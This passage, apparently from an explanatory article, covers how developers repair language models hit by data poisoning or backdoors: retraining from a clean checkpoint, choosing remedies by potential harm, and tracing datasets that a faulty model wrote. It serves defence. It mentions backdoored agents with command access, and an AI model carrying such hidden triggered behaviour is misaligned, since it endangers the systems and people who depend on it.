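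The most reliable repair is to return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the bad data, remove that data and repeat the rest of the training. If the data entered nine-tenths of the way through pretraining, the developer has to repeat the last tenth and all of post-training, or almost everything if it entered near the start. Retraining works only if the investigator has found all the bad examples, because the model could learn the same thing from any that remain.

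The choice of remedy should depend on how much harm the tampering could do. Corrective fine-tuning is a proportionate response to a model that gets a treaty date wrong, but a suspected backdoor in an agent that can run commands on a company's servers justifies going back to a clean checkpoint or switching to a different model. According to AI News, Microsoft's scanner can flag a model but not repair it, so a customer's main option is to discard the flagged model.

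The developer also needs a list of every dataset the faulty model wrote, rated or filtered, and of every other model trained on those datasets. Otherwise the repaired chatbot could learn 1499 again from quiz questions that the faulty one wrote.
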